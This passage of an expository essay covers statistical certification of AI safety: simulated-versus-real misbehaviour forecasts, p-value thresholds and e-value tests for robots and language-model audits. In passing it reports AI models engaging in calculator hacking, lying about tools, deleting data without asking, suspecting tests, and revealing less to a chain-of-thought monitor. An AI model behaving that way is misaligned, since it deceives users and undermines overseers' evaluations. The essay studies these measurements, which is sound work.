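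In the real data, the positive differences add up to 57.2 + 2.60 + 1.05 = 60.85, so another sign pattern is at least as extreme if its positive differences add up to no more than that. This requires the three largest differences to be negative. If harassment and hate are also negative, the four smallest can have any signs, because together they come to only 27.6. That gives 16 patterns. If hate is positive, only self-harm and violence can also be positive, which gives four more patterns. If harassment is positive, there are again four. The total is 24 of the 512 possible patterns, a fraction of 0.0469.

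The p-value would have been 0.0488 with 25 patterns and 0.0508 with 26, so two more patterns would have put the result above 0.05. That would have happened if the simulation had predicted 36.2 cases of harassment per 100,000 instead of 36.5.

H1 compares all 20 kinds, which have 1,048,576 possible patterns. About 689,000 of these favour the simulation at least as much as the real pattern does, so p = 0.6567. The simulation had a smaller penalty for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average penalty was larger. The whole rise in p from 0.199 comes from correcting the copying error.

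The choice of penalty matters here because common misbehaviour dominates the average. The difference for fabricated facts, which occurred 322 times per 100,000 answers, is about 230 times the difference for sexual content involving minors, which occurred 12 times per 100,000. A regulator would be unlikely to give fabricated facts so much more weight.

This p-value is super-uniform if the signs are independent and equally likely to be plus or minus. But H1 and H2 are claims about the average difference, and an average of zero does not make the signs equally likely. Suppose a method beats its rival by 1 point on 95% of topics and loses by 19 points on the other 5%. The two are equally good on average, but the method wins on all nine topics 63% of the time. The test then gives p = 1/512, or about 0.002. It therefore overstates the evidence for a forecasting method that is usually a little better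 but occasionally far off. The differences may not be independent either, since a flaw in the simulation can spoil several forecasts at once.

Williams and colleagues registered two hypotheses about forecasting, H1 as primary and H2 as secondary. If they had tested them in a fixed sequence, the failure of H1 would have ended the testing. Under Bonferroni's correction, H2 would have needed a p-value of 0.025 or lower. The case for the simulation over the difficult prompts rests more on its better record of predicting large changes than on p = 0.0469.

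### The forecast that missed by a factor of 21

For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 answers. After release the rate was 35.2.

Suppose OpenAI had set a limit of 10 per 100,000 for this behaviour and tested it on 100,000 simulated answers. The test would find about two cases at the predicted rate, which gives an exact binomial p-value of 0.003, and the model would pass easily. Once released, the model would then have shown the behaviour at three and a half times the limit. The calculation would still be correct, because the p-value is valid for answers drawn from the simulation, where the rate was low. A bigger simulated sample would have increased the false confidence, since 17 cases in a million answers give a p-value of about 10⁻²⁴.

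A simulation may differ from real use because people send different messages to the new model, or because the model runs in a different environment, with other software or tools that respond differently. Williams and colleagues measured these two effects separately by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Any gap between that replay and real use must come from the environment. Environmental differences caused most of the largest errors, and without them no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated answers with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since fixed.

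A tester could protect against such gaps by dividing the limit by a safety factor. Allowing for a 21-fold error lowers a limit of 10 per 100,000 to about 0.5 per 100,000 in the simulation and raises the number of clean answers needed from 30,000 to about 630,000. But 21-fold is only the worst error one team has seen so far for one model, and ζ does not bound the chance that the next error is worse.

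Real traffic changes too. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI adjusts its instructions to the model. H3 has the advantage of real data, but its guarantee applies only to two weeks in March.

The environment is much harder to copy for agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes replaying 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, with another language model imitating the tools. Astra's reasoning included the possibility that the model was in a test in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI treats the results as a signal about use inside the company and warns that outside use may differ.

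### Should a threshold decide?

In 2016 the American Statistical Association (ASA) issued a statement of six principles on p-values (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*). One principle is that business and policy decisions should not depend only on whether a p-value passes a threshold (Retraction Watch, 2016, *We're using a common statistical test all wrong*). In an editorial, Wasserstein (2019) went further and told readers not to conclude anything about practical importance from statistical significance. A commentary with 854 signatories proposed keeping p-values but no longer sorting results into "significant" and "nonsignificant".

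H2 illustrates their concern. Counts of 24 and 26 patterns are nearly the same evidence, so nobody should think better of the simulation because the count fell on one side of 25.6. Other statisticians wanted a stricter threshold instead. Patra and Jha describe a 2018 proposal to lower the default from 0.05 to 0.005, which H2 would not have met even in April. They also describe a reply that researchers should justify the level case by case.

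Defenders of significance thresholds start with the need to make decisions. Ioannidis (2019), in *The Importance of Predefined Rules and Prespecified Statistical Analyses*, argued against abandoning significance. *One case for keeping statistical significance beats the alternatives* (2019) summarises the argument that research often has to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether to approve a treatment. Mayo (2019) adds that researchers who use a threshold can still report the p-value. A task force appointed by the president of the American Statistical Association (ASA) agreed in its 2021 *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* that "thresholds are helpful when actions are required".

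For the release of a model, the defenders of thresholds have the better case. Besides releasing or withholding the model, a company can delay, add filters or start with a few users, but it still has to choose, and it has a commercial reason to interpret doubtful evidence in its own favour. A rule fixed in advance limits its freedom to do so. *(Excerpts from) ‘P-Value Thresholds’* (2019) quotes the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which took a similar position on clinical trials and accepted thresholds where the analysis plan had set out how to control false positives.

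Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI didn't define how large an increase in misbehaviour would count as significant. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) published the simulated rates as a check for regressions and concluded that "very significant increases" in misbehaviour were unlikely. OpenAI promised to investigate further if it saw "more substantial deterioration", but didn't say how much that would be. After release, extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 cases per 100,000 answers, and lying about tools rose from 65 to 207. OpenAI might not call these increases very significant, given how rare extremist content still is, and nobody can say whether its forecast was right because it stated no number beforehand.

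The ASA's principle still holds because it rules out only decisions based solely on whether a p-value passes a threshold. Calculator hacking would have passed a properly registered threshold with a valid p-value. A sensible release rule would require a small p-value, along with evidence that the simulation resembles real use and that the audit finds what it should.

### Who should choose α and ζ

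Whether a model passes can depend on the choice of limit. In the simulated coding tasks, 34 of Astra's 54,218 runs contained misbehaviour serious enough that a reasonable user would strongly object, such as deleting stored data without asking. The exact binomial p-value is 0.002 with a limit of one run in 1,000, so Astra passes, but 0.92 with a limit of one in 2,000, so it doesn't. OpenAI calls the prevalence "very low" but doesn't specify a limit.

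The previous model had 73 such runs. The difference is too large to be luck, but it shows only that the monitor flagged Astra less often. The monitor judges misbehaviour from the chain of thought, where Astra reveals less. One critic argues in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* that OpenAI is too quick to count some of the model's better behaviour as good news.

The significance level should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a tester has 10,000 answers, unsafe models fail on 0.1% of them, safe models fail on 0.05%, and developers submit equal numbers of safe and unsafe models. The table gives the rule with the lowest expected loss.

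| Cost of a false certification relative to a missed one | Failures allowed | Chance of certifying the unsafe model | Chance of refusing the safe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 7 | 22% | 13% |
| 5 times | 4 | 2.9% | 56% |
| 10 times | 3 | 1.0% | 73% |
| 100 times | 0 | 0.005% | 99% |

At ζ = 5% the tester would allow four failures. In this example, using this customary level implicitly treats certifying an unsafe model as about five to nine times as bad as refusing a safe one. That may be too strict for a chatbot that is sometimes rude, and it is far too lenient for one that could help with a weapon.

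Drug regulation offers a precedent for setting both numbers in public. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration, worried that some diabetes drugs might cause heart attacks, told manufacturers to estimate each drug's cardiovascular risk relative to a comparison group. Before approval, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for that relative risk had to be below 1.8. If it was above 1.3, the company had to run another trial after approval to bring it below 1.3. In the terms used here, the null hypothesis was that the drug multiplied the risk by at least 1.8 (or 1.3 for the later trial), and ζ was 2.5%, because only the upper end of the interval counted.

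Ruling out the lower limit takes a much larger trial. If a drug adds no risk, a trial needs about 122 heart attacks, strokes or similar events for a 90% chance of ruling out a factor of 1.8, and about 611 for the same chance of ruling out 1.3. The agency accepted weaker evidence at first so that patients would not have to wait for the larger trial.

A similar arrangement would suit language models, which already have two stages in the simulation before release and the audit of real traffic afterwards. The drug rule's relative limit would need care, because if each model is compared only with the previous one, three releases that each make misbehaviour 1.3 times as common leave it 2.2 times as common as at the start. A fixed limit on the rate of misbehaviour avoids this drift.

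Developers should not set α and ζ by themselves, because a false certificate mostly harms users and bystanders, while wrongly withholding one mostly harms the developer. Once a regulator has fixed both numbers, the company paying for the test can choose the sample size, since a larger sample mainly helps safe models pass.

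## Tests that can be checked at any time: e-values on a robot and in audits

The company has to choose that sample size before the test starts. As in the 59-prompt example, a p-value loses its guarantee if the tester extends the run after seeing a failure, and each further extension makes this worse. With α = 0.10 and ζ = 0.05, a model that passes 29 trials in a row has an exact binomial p-value of 0.9²⁹ = 0.047, so the tester can certify it. A test that allows one failure in 46 trials is also valid, with a false certification rate of at most 4.8%.

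Now suppose the tester plans for 29 trials, sees one failure, and extends the run to 46. A model right at the limit has two ways to get its certificate. It passes the first 29 trials with probability 4.7%. It fails once in the first 29 and then passes the next 17 with probability 29 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵ = 2.5%. The false certification rate is therefore 7.2%, and it keeps rising if the tester extends the run again:

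| Trials | Failures allowed | False certification rate of this test alone | Chance that a model at the limit has passed by now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 7.2% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 9.0% |
| 76 | 3 | 4.7% | 10.3% |

A tester who checks the p-value after every trial gets the same totals, because the p-value can first drop to 0.05 only at these four points.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that a tester who keeps checking the p-value without ever having to stop is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually. This applies to a model whose true risk is exactly at the 10% limit. Its observed failure rate wanders around 10%, and the gap between the observed rate and the limit, measured in standard errors, eventually exceeds any fixed value, although this can take a very long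 time. If the true risk is 12%, the observed rate settles near 12% and the total chance of a false rejection stays below 100%.

Statisticians call this problem optional stopping, and it can happen without bad intent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives the example of a team that watches a reliability dashboard and stops when the results first look good. Preregistering the sample size prevents the problem for a release test, but a system in use has no final sample size to preregister.

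### Evidence as a bet

An e-value is a non-negative number E, computed from data, whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. We can think of it as the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bettor cannot expect a profit, so a large payout is evidence that it is false. By Markov's inequality,

P(E ≥ 1/ζ) ≤ ζ.

At ζ = 0.05, the tester therefore certifies the model if E is at least 20.

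It follows that 1/E is a super-uniform p-value (counting any value above 1 as 1). For every u above 0 and up to 1,

P(1/E ≤ u) = P(E ≥ 1/u) ≤ u.

The advantage over an ordinary p-value is that the bettor can reinvest. Each trial multiplies the bettor's money by a new payout. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected value of that payout, given all past results, must be at most 1. The bettor may use past results to change the bet between trials. Under the null hypothesis, the expected amount of money at the end is at most 1 whatever stopping rule the bettor uses, so the product of the payouts is also an e-value. A sequence with this property is called an e-process.

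Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the bettor's money ever reaches 1/ζ is at most ζ. To see why, suppose the bettor stops on reaching 1/ζ, or after T trials if that hasn't happened. The bettor's expected money on stopping is at most 1, and it is at least 1/ζ times the probability of having reached 1/ζ, so that probability is at most ζ. Since this is true for every T, it is also true with no time limit.

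A tester can check the results after every trial and certify the model the first time the money reaches 20. One divided by the largest amount so far is a p-value that stays super-uniform however often it is checked. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* tests one implementation on 8,000 simulated streams of 500 missions, with a success rate exactly at the 80% limit and bets of many sizes. It finds that the 5% error limit holds.

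### Betting on a robot's safety margin

A robot's controller predicts where each command will take the robot, but its predictions are imperfect, so it keeps a safety margin. Too small a margin is dangerous, and too large a margin makes the robot slow or stuck. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) starts with a large margin known to be safe and uses data from driving to certify smaller ones.

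They give the robot's position and motion a safety score, which is negative if the robot is unsafe. In their maze experiment, the score depends on the distance to obstacles and the distance needed to brake, and it should not fall by more than a quarter in one step. The controller considers only commands whose predicted score satisfies this rule with the margin to spare. A margin fails at a step if the actual score is below the prediction by more than that margin. The null hypothesis is that the margin fails with probability at least α at every step, given everything that happened before. The steps do not have to be independent, which matters because each position of the robot depends on the last.

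In their example, α = 0.10, and the evidence is multiplied by 1.05 after a good step and by 0.55 after a failure. For a margin that fails exactly 10% of the time, the expected multiplier is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, and a higher failure rate makes it smaller. After 62 good steps in a row, the evidence is 1.05⁶² = 20.6, so the controller can certify the margin at ζ = 0.05.

More generally, a bet of size λ multiplies the evidence by 1 + λα after a good step and by 1 − λ(1 − α) after a failure. The example uses λ = 0.5. The largest permitted bet is 1/(1 − α), or 1.11, because with a larger bet a failure would make the evidence negative. With the largest bet, each good step multiplies the evidence by 1/0.9, so after n good steps it is 1/0.9ⁿ, which is one divided by the binomial p-value. It reaches 20 after 29 good steps, the same number as in the fixed-sample test. But the first failure multiplies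 the evidence by zero, and it stays at zero however many good steps follow.

The table shows how many steps each test needs in total to certify a margin.

| Failures so far | Fixed-sample test | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 62 | 39 | 29 |
| 1 | 46 | 75 | 57 | never |
| 2 | 61 | 88 | 75 | never |
| 3 | 76 | 102 | 92 | never |

The fixed-sample column is valid only if the tester commits to one row beforehand. In each of the other columns, a single 5% guarantee covers every row.

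The best bet depends on the true failure rate, which nobody knows. The multipliers 1.05 and 0.55 are the probabilities of a good step and of a failure under a 5.5% failure rate, divided by those under a 10% rate. (They are the inverse of Kaur's evidence ratio, with 5.5% as the safe rate.) Evidence therefore grows fastest with this bet if the true rate is 5.5%. The best bet is 0.89 for a rate of 2%, and it reaches 1.11 only if the margin never fails. Trakas and colleagues avoid choosing a single bet by dividing the initial dollar among several and adding up the results, since an average of e-values is also an e-value. One of the bets will usually be close to the best one, and if the dollar is split among five, that bet has to produce at most five times as much evidence.

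They test several margins at once without correcting for multiple tests. A larger margin never has more failures than a smaller one, so it always has at least as much evidence. If the controller falsely certifies any margin, it also falsely certifies the largest margin that has been insufficient throughout, which happens with probability at most ζ.

### A certificate about the past

The null hypothesis is that the margin is insufficient at every step. Rejecting it shows only that the risk was below α at some step before the certificate was issued. It doesn't identify that step or show that the risk is still low.

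Trakas and colleagues illustrate this with simulated daily losses on a stock, at α = ζ = 0.05. A margin of 2.3% receives a certificate on day 725, after losses have exceeded the margin on 21 days. The risk is below 5% on that day, but later rises above it again. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* gives a more extreme example, in which a simulated system receives a certificate at mission 14 and then fails 340 times in a row. Any sensible operator would then switch the system off, but the failures do not void the certificate, because Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching the threshold.

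To use a past certificate, a controller needs an assumption about how fast the risk can rise. Trakas and colleagues assume that the increase since any step of the test is at most

L₁ × (change in the robot's state) + L₂ × (change in the command) + Δ,

where L₁ and L₂ are known constants and Δ allows for changes in outside disturbances, such as a slippery floor. They certify margins at one limit, for example 25%, and allow a somewhat higher risk in use, for example 30%. The controller may use a certified margin only while the bound on the increase is at most the difference of five points. Otherwise it returns to the large margin. If L₁, L₂ or Δ is too small, the guarantee no longer applies, and ζ does not cover that mistake.

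Certificates therefore expire, and the controller has to keep starting new tests. All the tests share one ζ. The first gets about half of it, the second an eighth, and each later test less. The shares add up to ζ even if the tests never end, but later tests need more evidence to certify the same margin.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) places the same kind of bets on language models' answers and has the same difficulty. Its theorem against false certification requires that a setting that has become safe stays safe for the rest of the testing period. An operator worried about deterioration could run a second e-process with the opposite null hypothesis, that the system is still safe, and treat a large value as an alarm. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) uses e-processes to monitor a running control system with a limit on false alarms. ζ limits how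 often such an alarm interrupts a safe system, but not how often it misses a dangerous one.

### Results in a simulated maze

Trakas and colleagues ran each method 200 times on a simulated robot. The robot crossed a maze 9 metres square, with six interior walls and 13 cones, while random disturbances pushed it off course. The table shows their results for a 30% limit in use, certification at α = 0.25, and ζ = 0.20.

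| Method | Average margin, relative to the largest | Average time to finish | Steps that broke the safety-score rule | Runs in which the risk ever exceeded 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest margin throughout | 100% | 54.4 s | 0.0% | 0% |
| Certified margins, loosest bound on the increase in risk | 97% | 54.4 s | 0.1% | 0% |
| Certified margins, tightest bound | 52% | 51.3 s | 7.4% | 0% |
| Quantile tracking | 50% | 51.2 s | 8.0% | 65.5% |

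Quantile tracking, an existing method, raises the margin after a failure and lowers it otherwise, so that the failure rate approaches 30% in the long run. It was about as fast as the best certified version, but its risk exceeded the limit at some point in two thirds of the runs. Another method that controls only the long-run average exceeded the limit in 99.5% of runs. With certified margins, the risk never exceeded the limit under any of the five combinations of limits tested. False certificates occurred in at most 2.5% of runs, even where the allowed rate, ζ, was 20%.

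Certification achieved very little without a good bound on the increase in risk. With the loosest bound, the assumed drift in the disturbances alone uses up the five-point allowance in 100 steps, so a certificate expires no more than 20 seconds after its test began. When Trakas and colleagues certified at 20%, which doubles the allowance, the average margin under this bound fell from 97% to 82%. The tighter bounds use detailed knowledge of the obstacles. All the versions also require knowing the maximum size of the disturbances, how fast their distribution can change, and that they are equally likely to push in any direction. Engineers working on a real robot would have to establish all this separately.

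The 30% limit is also very loose. The robot can break the rule on one step without hitting a wall, but Trakas and colleagues also derive a bound on the chance that it ever becomes unsafe, and with these settings that bound reaches 100% after 12 steps, or 2.4 seconds. The results support their claim about the risk at each step, but don't provide a useful guarantee that the robot will get through the maze safely. The time saved was about three seconds out of 54.

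### Audits in which the next question depends on the last answer

People who test language models often try a few cases, notice that the model seems weak on one topic, ask more about it, and stop when they are convinced. Zhou and colleagues cite common advice to use only 10 to 50 cases. An ordinary p-value isn't valid for such an audit, because the testers didn't fix the cases or their number in advance.

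Zhou and colleagues define a failure mode as a group containing at least 5% of all inputs on which the model's accuracy is below a threshold. They run two tests at once:

- The model's null hypothesis is that there is no failure mode. Rejecting it means that the auditor has found one.
- The auditor's null hypothesis is that, from some point within a budget of m cases, every group the auditor picks has accuracy below the threshold. Rejecting it means that the model has passed the audit.

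Both hypotheses cannot be true together, so each test can use the full 5%.

The auditor bets that the model is wrong more often than the threshold allows. With a threshold of 85% and a bet on an accuracy of 50%, a wrong answer multiplies the evidence by 0.50/0.15 = 3.3 and a right one by 0.50/0.85 = 0.59. Three wrong answers in a row raise the evidence from 1 to 37, enough to reject the null hypothesis that the model meets the threshold. If the group's accuracy is 50%, this takes roughly ten cases. At 75% accuracy, even the best bet takes about 90. In the strongest version of the test, the auditor adjusts the bet while learning and divides the initial stake over many possible starting times, because it may take a while to find the weak group.

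The first experiment used 448 difficult science questions, with simulated right and wrong answers. In the versions with a failure mode, the model was at least 85% accurate in biology and physics but weak in chemistry, where its accuracy was between 25% and 40% in the worst version. Each audit could use up to 250 questions, and Zhou and colleagues repeated each one 100 times. An auditor who already knew where to find the weakness needed as few as 15 to 25 questions, at least 90% fewer than the maximum. An automated auditor that had to find the weakness needed more questions, but clearly did better than audits with a sampling plan fixed beforehand. Zhou and colleagues show most of these reductions only as plots, though they say some audits reached a conclusion with as few as 20 cases.

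The second experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from hospital notes. People had checked 81 notes in 28 categories, 2,268 items in all. The system agreed with them on 88% of the items, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories, and 11 categories were below the 83% threshold. The auditor was not given the accuracy of any category, but it learned to sample the weak ones much more often. Again, the strongest version needed the fewest labels of any auditor without that information.

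Passing such an audit is much weaker evidence than failing it. After the full budget of m cases (40 in the main experiments), the test certifies the model if the results show that the auditor picked at least one group on which the model's accuracy is acceptable. An incompetent auditor will pick such a group even if the model has a serious failure mode elsewhere. In the first experiment, the audits with fixed sampling plans often passed models that had a failure mode. Because the auditor's null hypothesis was false, these passes were not formally false certifications, and the 5% limit did not apply to them.

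Zhou and colleagues prove that the two hypotheses become exact opposites if m grows without limit and the auditor is certain to eventually find a failure mode whenever one exists. No auditor with 40 cases meets these conditions, so a regulator who receives a passed audit should ask for evidence of the auditor's skill, as with OpenAI's audit for new misbehaviour.

They also prove that no valid test can usefully certify a model before the budget runs out, because the auditor might still find a failure mode with the remaining cases. Early stopping therefore shortens audits of bad models more than audits of good ones.

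### Choosing ζ after seeing the data

Another weakness of ordinary p-values is that the tester must choose ζ before seeing them. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, describe two treatments for the same disease, one of which turns out during the trial to cause more side effects. It would be natural to demand stronger evidence that this treatment works, but nobody knew about the side effects when they wrote the plan.

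Peter Grünwald argued in 2024 that e-values allow such a change. His argument assigns a greater loss to stronger false claims. Suppose the loss from a false certificate issued at level ζ is 1/ζ, which is 20 at the 5% level and 100 at the 1% level. If ζ is fixed in advance, the expected loss for an unsafe model is P(p ≤ ζ) × 1/ζ, which is at most 1.

Suppose the tester has a p-value that is uniform for a model at the limit, and reports the strictest level the model passes, either 1% or 5%. The model gets a 1% certificate with probability 0.01 and a 5% certificate with probability 0.04. The expected loss is 0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 20 = 1.8, which is above 1. Adding a 0.1% level raises it to 2.7, and it has no upper limit if the tester can keep adding stricter levels.

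With an e-value, the tester may issue a certificate at level ζ only if E ≥ 1/ζ. The loss 1/ζ is then never more than E, no matter which level the tester picks or why. For an unsafe model, the expected value of E is at most 1, so the expected loss is too. According to Brannath and Fischer, Grünwald also proved that every test with this guarantee is based on e-values if it cannot be improved.

This guarantee limits the average loss, not the frequency of false certificates. After a single good step in the robot example, E is 1.05, and a tester could issue a certificate at ζ = 95%. A robot whose margin is exactly at the limit would receive that certificate 90% of the time. The expected loss is only 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945, so the guarantee holds, but the certificate provides almost no evidence of safety. A regulator should therefore set a maximum ζ in advance, such as 5%, and let testers report a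 stricter level when the evidence supports it. Testers must calculate that level from the value of E when they stop, not the largest value E has reached. The largest value can have an expectation above 1, so it is not an e-value, although Ville's inequality allows a tester to certify with it at a fixed ζ.

### Lower power, and the link to clinical trials

These freedoms reduce power when the sample size is fixed. With 46 trials and α = 0.10, the exact binomial test certifies a model with a 2% risk 77% of the time. The e-value test with λ = 0.8 certifies it only 45% of the time, because it can succeed within 46 trials only if the first 39 are clean. With λ = 0.5, the e-value test cannot certify the model within 46 trials.

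The e-value test, however, can continue. With λ = 0.8 it will eventually certify this model with probability 1, after about 60 trials on average, whereas the binomial test stops after 46 trials and refuses to certify 23% of such models. In *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) note that Ville's inequality guarantees a test's validity but not its efficiency. They show that for tests based on likelihood ratios, such as these bets, the average time to a decision is roughly ln(1/ζ) divided by the average growth in log evidence per trial.

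Statisticians who design clinical trials have worked on a similar problem for more than 30 years. In an adaptive design, they analyse the data partway through a trial and may then change how the rest of the trial runs, for example by enrolling more patients. To control the error rate, they calculate how much of the allowed error remains after the first stage.

The same method solves the problem of the tester who saw one failure in 29 trials. Suppose the original plan was to certify the model if it failed at most once in 46 trials. After one failure in 29, a model at the 10% limit would still pass if the remaining 17 trials were clean, which has probability 0.9¹⁷ = 16.7%. The tester may therefore replace those 17 trials with any new test whose false certification rate is at most 16.7%, such as 32 trials with at most one failure. If the first 29 trials were clean, the new test's rate can be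 as high as 48%, and seven more clean trials are enough. After two failures, the original plan can no longer pass, so the permitted rate is zero. The overall false certification rate stays at or below 4.8%, even though the tester chose the second stage after seeing the first.

Brannath and Fischer prove that adaptive designs and tests based on products of e-values are formally equivalent. Dividing the allowance by ζ gives the first-stage e-value, which here is 9.6 after no failures, 3.3 after one, and 0 after two or more. Dividing the final verdict (1 for a certificate, 0 for none) by the allowance gives the second-stage e-value. Their product is 1/ζ if the tester certifies the model and 0 otherwise. Conversely, multiplying any e-value test's evidence by ζ and capping the result at 1 turns the test into an adaptive design.

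Designers of clinical trials try to use all of the permitted error, because unused error means lost power. E-value tests usually leave some unused, and Brannath and Fischer show that they can often be improved for that reason. But a trial that has ended with evidence of 0 cannot be resumed, and one that ended at exactly 20 cannot support a stricter claim than 5%. A developer with one planned release test has little need to resume it or make a stricter claim, and would do better with the exact binomial test or an adaptive design. The loss of power is usually worth accepting for a system that runs for years with no final stage to plan. Farzaneh and Simeone cover a middle case, a version of Learn then Test that needs fewer labelled examples because it uses e-processes to decide which settings to keep testing.
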